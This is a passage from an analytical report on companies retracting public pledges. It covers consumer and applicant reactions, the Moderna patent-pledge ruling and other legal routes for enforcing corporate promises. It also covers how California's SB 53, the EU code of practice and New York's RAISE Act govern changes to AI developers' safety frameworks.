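Jennifer Tatara, one of the researchers, adds in DePaul University's *The high cost of retraction in brand activism* that retracting a stance does not win over opponents, and that silence works about as well as reaffirming it. So a company that backs down may lose supporters without gaining anyone. As a rough illustration, if a firm makes half its sales to committed supporters of its stance and half to committed opponents, Conway and Boxell's figures imply that taking the stance raises its sales by 3.5% (half of 19%, less half of 12%). If supporters then react to a retraction as opponents reacted to the stance, and the opponents it lost don't come back, sales fall by 6%. Most customers feel less strongly, and many never hear about the change, which probably helps explain why the average across the S&P 500 was zero.

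Supporters in the experiments thought the brand less hypocritical when it justified its retraction by a basic need, such as the safety of its employees, although Tatara says this doesn't necessarily restore goodwill. The experiments measured opinions rather than purchases, and people don't always shop according to their opinions.

### What applicants infer

Job applicants may care more than customers about a withdrawn promise, because they would have to work under whatever replaces it. *Diversity, equity, and inclusion regression*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in September 2026, reports four experiments with 1,375 Black American participants. Some participants judged an organisation that had removed or weakened a diversity statement it published two years earlier, and others judged one that had kept its statement. Participants thought the organisations that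 had removed or weakened their statements were less sincerely committed to avoiding prejudice, and expected to feel less of a sense of belonging there.

Both removing the statement and watering it down had this effect, so softening a pledge may not spare a company the damage if people notice. The effect persisted when the researchers reminded participants of state laws against such programmes or told them that many organisations were doing the same. Participants were rating organisations in an experiment, not turning down real jobs, so the results can't show how many recruits a company would lose.

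### Expired targets and withdrawn bans

Not all of this applies to AI companies' principles. A company can miss an emissions target while honestly trying to meet it, but withdrawing a weapons ban is a deliberate choice. The mild treatment of missed targets may therefore reflect some sympathy that a withdrawn ban wouldn't get. The experiments on retraction are probably a better guide to how the public feels about Google or OpenAI, since they concern a company that changes its mind.

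A removed ban is also easier to report on than a target that a company has stopped mentioning. A weaker verb on page 20 of a safety framework is more like the 320 vanished targets, because readers have to know what was there before to notice the change.

For AI developers, the most directly relevant worry is that candour attracts criticism. Anthropic drew heavy criticism for openly giving up its pledge to pause, while xAI kept quiet about its changes, though outsiders still noticed some of them. Jiang and colleagues measured whether disclosing more attracts more criticism for three companies' climate targets, but nobody has yet done so for AI developers.

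Share prices are little help in measuring what the main AI cases cost the companies. Neither OpenAI in January 2024 nor Anthropic in February 2026 had publicly traded shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was publicly traded, but it published its quarterly results on the day Google dropped its weapons ban, so an event study couldn't separate the effects of the two announcements.

Evidence about shoppers doesn't apply well to the military bans, because the customer that cared most about them was the Pentagon, which wanted them removed. Conway and Boxell weight each group's reaction by its share of sales and by how many of its members have heard about the company's stance, and a defence department that reads every contract has heard about every supplier's stance. Folsz and Grumbach found no general penalty for companies that kept their diversity programmes against the government's wishes,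 but most of those companies sell mainly to buyers other than the government. Anthropic kept two limits that the Pentagon objected to, and lost its Pentagon work.

The evidence applies best to staff. Developers compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom chose an employer partly for its principles, and several Google employees resigned over the company's classified deal with the Pentagon. The diversity experiments suggest that such employees may not accept "our rivals are doing it too" as an excuse, although that was the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause. The comparison isn't exact, because a diversity statement concerns how an organisation will treat applicants, while a weapons ban concerns what their work will do to other people.

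## Whether courts will hold a company to its pledge

Shoppers, investors and journalists seldom punish a company for abandoning a pledge. A court can, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a claim that fits an existing area of law. English and American courts don't generally enforce a bare promise. Claimants must show that they gave something in return, which makes a contract, or that they relied on the promise and would be worse off if the company withdrew it. They may also be able to argue that the company misled them, or that it took on responsibility for their safety by publishing a policy about it.

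Of the seven main cases, Moderna's is the clearest test. In July 2024 the High Court in London decided what the company's promise about its Covid-19 patents meant, whether it bound Moderna and when it ended. Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…* calls the ruling the first in the world on that pledge.

### Moderna's promise and its update

Moderna made its pledge publicly on 8 October 2020, before regulators in Europe or the United States had authorised any Covid-19 vaccine. The company promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic against companies making vaccines to fight it. It also offered to license the patents for the period after the pandemic.

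Two of those companies, Pfizer and BioNTech, had been working together on a vaccine since January 2020. In July they had agreed to supply the UK government with 30 million doses if regulators approved it. They learned of Moderna's pledge around the day it appeared.

On 7 March 2022 Moderna announced that it was "updating" its pledge and would never enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It said that supply was no longer a barrier elsewhere, and that it expected companies using its technology there to respect its patents, which it would license on commercially reasonable terms. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not end its Covid-19 emergency until May 2023.

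Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States and Germany in August 2022, and later in several other European countries. It asked for money for sales after 8 March 2022 and did not try to take the rival vaccine off the market. In the English case, one judge, Richard Meade, found one of Moderna's two patents invalid and the other valid and infringed. Another judge, Jonathan Richards, dealt with the pledge.

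### How the judge read the pledge

Under UK law, doing something with a patent owner's consent does not infringe the patent. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna's pledge was consent, and that Moderna could not withdraw it until the pandemic ended. In *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc*, Richards (2024) considered each of Moderna's counterarguments.

Moderna argued that the pledge had never covered these two rivals because its patents weren't holding them back. They were already developing their vaccine, had signed contracts to deliver it and insisted that the technology was their own. Richards rejected this because the pledge applied to anyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic" and acknowledged that other vaccines in development might use Moderna's technology. A company can also infringe a patent while sincerely believing that it doesn't.

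Moderna next argued that the pandemic had ended in Britain by July 2021, when the country had more vaccine than it could use. Richards thought that a pandemic ending country by country was a contradiction in terms. Plentiful vaccine wouldn't necessarily end it either, since in October 2020 nobody knew how well the vaccines would work or how many people would take them. Pfizer and BioNTech said the pandemic lasted until 5 May 2023, when the WHO's emergency committee advised ending the emergency, but Moderna's statement hadn't mentioned that emergency. Richards concluded that the pledge had no clear end date, though he preferred Pfizer and BioNTech's reading if he had to choose.

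They still lost, because of the last paragraph of Moderna's statement. American listed companies routinely add a paragraph about "forward-looking statements" to their press releases. A 1995 law protects companies from investors' lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, if they identify the predictions and include meaningful warnings. Moderna's paragraph said that its forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees" and that readers should not place undue reliance on them.

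Richards accepted that this was largely boilerplate written for investors. But he thought a vaccine maker would also take it to mean that Moderna could change its mind during the pandemic, and that the pledge wasn't a promise even before it did so. Pfizer and BioNTech objected that such a pledge would be pointless, because no manufacturer would spend large sums relying on an assurance that Moderna could cancel at any time. Richards answered that manufacturers could still learn from it that Moderna would probably respond favourably if they asked for a contract.

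### No contract and no waiver

Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge was an offer to the world, which they had accepted by making vaccines. Richards applied the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna has its headquarters. Under that law, a contract requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning something given in exchange.

The judge found no offer, no acceptance and nothing given in exchange. Moderna had made no offer because it had told readers that it was promising nothing, and the vague end date also suggested that there was no offer. He explained acceptance with a textbook example, in which someone returns a lost watch after its owner has offered a reward. The finder may be claiming the reward or may simply be honest, and a court has to look at the circumstances to tell which. Pfizer and BioNTech would have made their vaccine anyway, because it was good business and they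 had contracts to fulfil. They had also conceded that they did not claim to have relied on the pledge. For the same reasons, they had given Moderna nothing in exchange for the pledge.

They also argued that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. A waiver gives up a right for good. The two sides' experts, a retired federal appeals judge and a law professor, disagreed about whether a temporary promise not to sue could count as a waiver. Richards sided with the professor, who thought it could not. He added that even a valid waiver can be retracted until the other party has materially changed its position in reliance on it, which Pfizer and BioNTech had not done. In any case, a waiver under American law would not have helped them in a claim about UK patents.

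That left simple consent, which needs no contract. A patent is only a right to stop others from using an invention, so an owner who says it won't enforce the patent is in effect consenting to others using the invention. But consent without a contract can be withdrawn at any time, and Richards held that Moderna didn't have to give notice. Moderna's 2022 update withdrew its consent clearly enough, even though the company had not declared the pandemic over.

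| Whose reading | Protection ended | Length of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna's fallback argument | July 2021 | About 9 months |
| The court's | 7 March 2022 | 17 months |
| Pfizer and BioNTech's | 5 May 2023 | Almost 31 months |

The finding of consent did Moderna little harm, because it wasn't claiming for sales before March 2022. It had only reserved the right to argue that damages for later sales should reflect the head start its rivals had gained earlier. That argument is harder to make if Moderna had consented to the earlier sales. The 14 months between the court's date for the end of that consent and the date its rivals argued for mattered much more to both sides, since Moderna could now claim for sales in that period.

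### Boilerplate or fair warning

Jorge Contreras, a University of Utah law professor who has written at length about patent pledges, welcomed the ruling's recognition that a public pledge can have legal effect. But in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (Contreras, 2024), he argued that Richards had given the disclaimer far too much weight. Companies attach this language to press releases to prevent shareholder lawsuits, and it almost certainly played no part in how Moderna first conceived the pledge. He would have held Moderna to its word until May 2023. He also worries that letting patent owners retract pledges at will would hurt companies in industries that rely on them, such as telecommunications and computing.

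Contreras is probably right about why the paragraph exists, but Moderna's version wasn't entirely standard. It specifically listed the company's "stance with respect to enforcement and licensing" of its patents among the statements that were not promises. The paragraph was at the end of the page, and a vaccine maker's lawyer who read that far would have noticed the wording.

Contreras also thinks Pfizer could have proved reliance. He argues that even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine anyway, it would have charged a different price had it expected to pay Moderna a royalty. This is plausible, and it is a little surprising that the two companies didn't make this argument. They may have had no evidence that anyone considered the pledge when setting prices. They may also have found it awkward to claim that they had counted on Moderna's permission while also saying they didn't need it.

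A small manufacturer that had built a factory because of the pledge would have been a more sympathetic defendant, since it could have shown a loss. Moderna's warning against undue reliance would still have counted against the manufacturer, and the ruling doesn't settle how such a company would have fared.

### What became of the pledge issue

In Britain, the ruling on the pledge seems to be final. Klos (2025), in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*, reported that the pledge trial had concluded. Pfizer and BioNTech appealed against Meade's ruling on the valid patent, but the appeal was about whether the invention was new and whether it was obvious, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Moderna Patent held Valid and Infringed by the English Court of Appeal* (2025). They lost in August 2025 and applied to the UK Supreme Court (2025), again on the patent's validity. If the patent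 stands, Moderna can seek damages in separate proceedings.

American courts have taken longer to reach the question. Pfizer and BioNTech raised the pledge in Massachusetts too, but in April 2024 the judge paused the case while the US patent office reviewed two of Moderna's three patents, according to Goodwin's *Moderna litigation against BioNTech and Pfizer stayed pending IPR* (2024). The office found both unpatentable in March 2025. Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna's mRNA Patents Unpatentable* notes that the third patent is still in the case, so the court may yet have to decide whether the pledge gave rivals an implied licence. Moderna's appeal over the other two was still pending in July 2026, when Noonan's *A return to normalcy* (2026) reviewed the disputes between vaccine makers.

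Noonan also found that none of the companies suing over Covid-19 vaccine patents had asked a court to stop a rival's sales. They are seeking money instead, and he sees this as a remnant of the restraint they showed during the pandemic. So some of the restraint Moderna pledged has survived as a custom, even though the court held that Moderna was free to drop its pledge.

Companies that benefit from another company's pledge can protect themselves by asking for a licence while that company is still willing to grant one. Pinsent Masons' *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges* similarly advises businesses to keep reassessing whether they need a licence. People who don't do business with the company seldom have that option.

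### When people did rely on a promise

Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, had a much stronger claim of reliance than Pfizer did. In the late 1970s, managers at U.S. Steel told them that two ageing mills would stay open as long as they were profitable. The workers accepted changes that raised productivity, and some passed up other jobs or bought houses. When the company announced in 1979 that it would close the mills, the union sued.

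Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts can enforce a promise without a contract if the promisor should have expected people to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. In *Local 1330 v. United States Steel* (1980), a union tried to hold the company to a promise to keep its mills open if they were profitable. A federal appeals court ruled for U.S. Steel because it accepted the company's way of calculating profit, under which the mills were losing money. The union had calculated profit differently and found that the mills were profitable.

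The mills' case resembles AI developers' if-then commitments, where the developer also decides whether its model has reached the threshold. English claimants are worse off, because courts there usually allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, not as a ground for suing.

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI looked more promising in some respects, since he had given the organisation $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit research lab that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He sued in August 2024, arguing that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had abandoned that mission and enriched themselves by turning the lab into a commercial business.

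The claims that went to the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives money for a stated charitable purpose, and whoever holds the money must use it for that purpose. Such a trust is a much stronger basis for a lawsuit than a blog post, because the law already treats the money as committed.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against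 OpenAI* quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains, so they never decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved badly himself by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

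The verdict shows how a gradual retreat from a pledge can defeat a lawsuit, though it did not settle whether an AI company's founding mission binds it. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 and took on more outside investment in stages. Musk sued four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. When a company changes gradually, a donor who sues at the first sign may look premature, but may be too late by the time the change is obvious. This helps the company whether or not it planned the change that way.

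Most people who care about OpenAI's mission couldn't have brought the case because they never gave OpenAI money. State attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts on the public's behalf. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure only after it accepted conditions, including that the nonprofit would keep control.

### Promises to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company without showing that a contract existed or that anyone relied on the company's statements. It can act if the statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, or if the company's practices cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid. Many FTC cases concern pledges in privacy policies, which few customers read.

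Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' personal information. When it collapsed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that allowed a sale only to a buyer in a related business who took over the whole website and kept its privacy promise. Many state attorneys general objected that any sale would break the promise. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

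The case of Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, is closer to that of a company rewriting its pledge. Its privacy policy promised not to sell or rent customers' details without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting them to marketers, and only later changed the policy to allow this. The FTC objected both to the original breach and to Gateway's applying the new policy to people who had given their details under the old one. In the 2004 settlement, Gateway agreed not to make such retroactive changes without customers' consent and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

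A company may change its promise for the future, but it can't simply use the new wording to escape what it owes people who dealt with it under the old wording.

The FTC applied this to AI in January 2024, when it warned companies that sell access to AI models to honour their promises about customers' data, including promises not to use it secretly for training. In February it added that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosened its data practices, for instance to train AI, and told people only through a quiet, retroactive edit to its terms. Both warnings relied on existing law and created no new rules.

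Such cases have limited force. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the agency's priorities. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and instead obtains an order the company must obey for years. Breaking that order can be expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. As with GSK's integrity agreement, the company's promise became much harder to abandon once a government agency made it a legal duty.

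### False statements about ethics

Consumer law can also apply to statements about how a company treats people other than its customers. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using suppliers whose workers endured low pay, dangerous conditions and abuse. Nike denied much of this in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike for false advertising. At the time, California let anyone bring such a case on behalf of the public, so Kasky didn't need to show that Nike's statements had led him to buy its shoes.

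Nike argued that the First Amendment protected its statements as part of a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that a company's factual claims to potential customers about its own operations are commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions.

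No court ever decided whether the statements challenged in Kasky v. Nike were false. The ruling became less useful to campaigners in 2004, when California voters changed the law to require that private claimants have lost money or property. Kasky also complained about Nike's descriptions of what it was already doing, and a company that openly announces it will no longer do something gives campaigners much less to challenge as false.

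Investors who sue for securities fraud face a similar problem. They must show that a company made a false or misleading statement about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Courts rarely accept a code of ethics as such a statement.

The leading case is *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2017. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly stressed the company's ethical standards after an earlier scandal. He resigned in 2010 when an investigation found that he had broken them, including by submitting inaccurate expense reports that concealed a personal relationship with a contractor. The company's shares fell, and a pension fund sued. The court rejected the suit, holding that a code of ethics describes what a company aspires to and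 doesn't guarantee that everyone complies. Otherwise, the court reasoned, almost any misconduct by an executive would be securities fraud.

Concrete statements are legally riskier than general pledges because a court can compare them with the facts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the mining company Vale for fraud after a dam at one of its Brazilian mines collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The agency alleged that Vale had misled investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. Vale's claims concerned inspections and stability certificates. The company settled for $55.9 million in 2023.

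A pledge about future conduct falls between HP's values and Vale's certificates. It is false when made only if the company didn't intend to keep it or described its current plans inaccurately. A sincere promise that the company later regrets isn't fraud, and the 1995 law that led to Moderna's disclaimer further protects listed companies against investors' claims.

### Policies as evidence of responsibility

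People who live near a mine or pipeline can also cite a parent company's published policies as evidence that it was responsible for how its subsidiary operated. If it was, they argue, it owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them. They aren't asking the court to enforce the policies. Suing the parent helps when the subsidiary is too poor to pay or the local courts can't handle the case.

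In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's operator and its British parent, Vedanta, in England, claiming that the mine had poisoned the rivers they depended on. Vedanta had published a report describing how it oversaw environmental standards at its mines. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to continue. It held that a parent can owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant part of a subsidiary's work. The duty may also arise if the parent says in published materials that it exercises such control when it doesn't. Its failure to act could then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

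Two years later, in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the court considered claims by more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta over oil leaks from pipelines run by Shell's Nigerian subsidiary. Lower courts had thrown the case out, but the Supreme Court reversed them, holding that Shell's internal control documents and public reports made it at least arguable that the parent had helped manage the pipelines. It also rejected the idea that group-wide policies can never create a duty of care. The case went back to the High Court.

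Both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, and no English court has yet awarded damages against a parent company on this basis. Even so, the villagers got further than most people who invoke a corporate policy, and their claims didn't depend on their having read the policy.

American courts have been less receptive. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued over the retailer's code of conduct, which required suppliers to meet labour standards and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect their factories. A federal appeals court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised the workers that it would, so it had no duty to them to carry out inspections.

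### Applying this to a withdrawn AI ban

If an AI developer promised not to build weapons, deleted the promise some years later and then signed a military contract, much as Google did, most people who objected to the change wouldn't qualify as claimants under any of the legal routes.

| Route | Who could sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who gave the company something in exchange | A general announcement is rarely an offer, and the company can usually revise it |
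| Promissory estoppel | Someone who acted on the promise and lost by it | Proving the loss and a clear enough promise |
| Consumer protection | The FTC, a state, or in some states a customer who lost money | The company changed its words before its conduct |
| Securities fraud | Investors who traded on a false statement | The promise was probably sincere when made |
| Duty of care | People the technology injured | The company's policy may show no control over the customer |
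| Charitable trust | Attorneys general and some donors | Applies only to money held for a charitable purpose |

Employees have the best argument that they relied on the principles, since some researchers took a job, or turned down a better-paid one, because of them. But their employment contracts seldom mention the principles, and most American employees can leave or be dismissed at any time, so a court might well conclude that their remedy was to resign. California law forbids employers to persuade people to move for a job by knowingly misrepresenting the kind of work, but this would help only if the company was already planning the military work when it hired them.

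Customers would struggle to show a loss, because someone who chose a chatbot for its maker's refusal to do military work could cancel the subscription when the refusal ended. A customer who had given the company personal data under an old privacy promise would have a much stronger claim, because Gateway's case dealt with that situation.

People injured by a weapon have lost the most, but they probably didn't rely on the pledge, and the military, not the supplier, chose the target. If the supplier had promised to monitor how the customer used its software, the injured people could try to argue that the supplier had publicly undertaken responsibility for that use, as in Vedanta's case. That would go well beyond the English rulings, since a customer isn't a subsidiary and an army is much harder to supervise than a mine. Under Google's 2026 deal, the company reportedly has no veto over how the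 Pentagon uses its models, which makes such a claim even weaker.

Whether a court enforces a pledge can depend on its wording as well as on who sues. A court could apply Google's weapons ban much more easily than a statement of values. But like Moderna's pledge, the ban had no clear end date, and both Google and Anthropic had told readers they might revise their policies. After the Moderna ruling, a company could reasonably expect such wording to defeat a claim that it had made a binding offer to the public.

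The most enforceable AI promise in the main cases may be the unpublished condition that Google reportedly accepted when it bought DeepMind in 2014. If it was part of the sale contract, the sellers gave Google a company in exchange. But normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can also agree to release each other, so an outsider couldn't have kept the condition in place.

Courts are therefore more likely to penalise a developer that secretly breaks a ban still posted on its website than one that deletes the ban first. This gives companies a reason to be honest about a retraction. But a developer can make itself fairly safe from penalties by editing a web page before it changes its behaviour, and readers may not notice the edit, as the revisions of AI safety frameworks show. Laws written for AI developers now partly address this problem by requiring them to publish and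 explain some of their changes.

### Why lawyers prefer vague pledges

Legal risk also affects how companies write pledges. HP escaped liability because its code was aspirational, whereas Vale got into trouble over specific claims about its dams. A lawyer comparing the two cases would advise a client to publish values instead of facts. Moderna's case gives companies another reason to include a disclaimer, which is easy to add and which most readers skip.

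Some companies respond by publishing less. After the California ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report and did not publish one again until 2005. Kasky had sued to make Nike tell the truth about its factories, but outsiders ended up with less information about them. Wal-Mart's victory similarly gives companies a reason to reserve the right to inspect their suppliers without promising to do it.

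Courts should not leave pledges alone. Without the threat of a lawsuit, a company could also publish specific falsehoods, which are more harmful than vague aspirations because people act on them. But the same threat covers three different things: lying about present practice, failing at something the company honestly tried to do, and changing its mind. A company can avoid liability for lying by telling the truth, but it can avoid all risk from the other two only by promising nothing definite.

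American securities law already distinguishes somewhat between predictions and statements of fact, protecting labelled predictions while leaving companies liable for false factual claims. AI developers could use the same distinction. They could state precisely which tests they have run and which safeguards are in place, and accept liability if those statements are false, while describing future plans as plans. Readers would then know which sentences they could rely on. But a commitment to pause or to stay out of weapons work is about the future, so this approach would not make companies liable for breaking the promises people care about most. To make those binding, a company would have to put them in a contract with someone who has both the right to sue and a reason to do it.

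## Which rules now bind AI companies to their safety promises

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require the largest AI developers to have a frontier safety framework and follow it, and that allow a public authority to act if they don't. But the developers write the frameworks themselves and can still change them.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its rules on frameworks apply only to covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

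The law does not cover a model trained with less computing than its threshold, however capable the model is. Developers that learn to train more efficiently could build some of their best models without being subject to the law. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, such as how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards, so a company can meet its requirements with a framework that promises rather little.

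The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The law also sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require any official to accept it, so a company could justify dropping a promise by writing that its rivals had never made it.

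SB 53 forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage.

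Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company is also liable if it breaks its own framework. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have a framework, and a far smaller share for the market leaders.

The law may do more to expose violations than to penalize them. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents are likely to know about a broken promise long before any outsider does, and developers may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

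SB 53 does not bind AI companies to their bans on military use, and it would not have bound Google to its weapons ban even if the company had kept it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

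According to Zhu, companies that accept the safety chapter must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Each update needs a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and the company must send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The public may see less, because under the code companies have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

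The code also contains something like a pause rule. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. The company writes the criteria, but the AI Office can question whether they satisfy the Act.

A company that leaves the code is still bound by the Act. It must show compliance in some other way, which probably means answering more questions, and it loses any credit the Commission gives for code commitments when setting a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

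### New York's RAISE Act

New York weakened its law before it took effect. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that version with a scheme closely modelled on California's.

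New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk explains that large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

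New York added a regulator, its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules as well as enforce them. The department could perhaps settle what counts as a material modification, which California's law leaves open. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

### Deleting a promise to pause

Suppose a developer covered by all three regimes has promised in its framework to pause training if its safeguards fall behind, and then deletes the promise on Monday 1 March 2027.

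| Regime | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, if the company has signed | The updated framework and a changelog stating how and why it changed | The AI Office | 8 March |
| California | The new framework and a justification | The public, on the company's website | 31 March |
| New York | Much the same as in California | The public | Probably 31 March |

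None of these rules forbids the deletion, and the company needs no one's permission. It may not have to mention the pause specifically. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both the Californian and the European duties with an account that names only a general type of commitment, which is how companies described about a third of the material changes in Zhu's study.

If a model had passed the relevant threshold in February and the company had kept training without the safeguards, the company would have broken its own framework. Deleting the promise in March wouldn't undo that violation, and California could seek a penalty. There would have been no violation if the company had deleted the promise first.

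SB 53 doesn't specify which version of a company's safety promises binds it between the day it deletes a promise and the deadline for publishing the change. The company might resume training on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. A lawyer for the state could argue that the old promise misled people because it was still on the website. A cautious developer would therefore publish the new text on the day it changed.

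In Europe, a signatory that deleted its own promise would still have to follow the code's rule about acceptable risk. It could get some of the same freedom by loosening its criteria, but it would have to explain that change to the AI Office too, which might find the new criteria too lax to comply with the Act. California's attorney general has no such power over the content of a framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

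SB 53's 30-day rule may not have applied when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. It published the first version of that framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

A regulator could dispute this division. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. If a court judged documents by their function instead of their titles, Anthropic might have to comply with both the policy and its compliance framework. Even if only the compliance framework counts, the ban on misleading statements covers anything the company says about how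 it manages catastrophic risk, including in its voluntary policy.

Having two documents helps readers tell which promises carry a penalty and lets the company publish ambitious goals without risking a fine for an honest failure. But the promises outsiders argue about most are in the document with less legal force. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would now pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it kept.

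The compliance framework, though a legal document, also tends to follow the voluntary policy. Anthropic revised its risk tiers on 2 March 2026, six days after the new policy dropped the pause. It changed a threshold for automated research on 24 July, 16 days after another revision of the policy, citing alignment with that policy. The framework reached its fourth version in about seven months.

Outsiders can't check most of these changes because the first three versions have been withdrawn. In the March changelog entry, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic says it revised the tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text, readers can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

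Anthropic may still have complied fully with SB 53. The law requires a company to publish its current framework and justify material changes, but not to list the changes or keep old versions online. The only text a company must keep is what it redacts from published documents, for five years. The attorney general could presumably demand the old versions in an investigation, but anyone else would need to find a saved copy.

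### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet. The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the allegation, arguing that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous.

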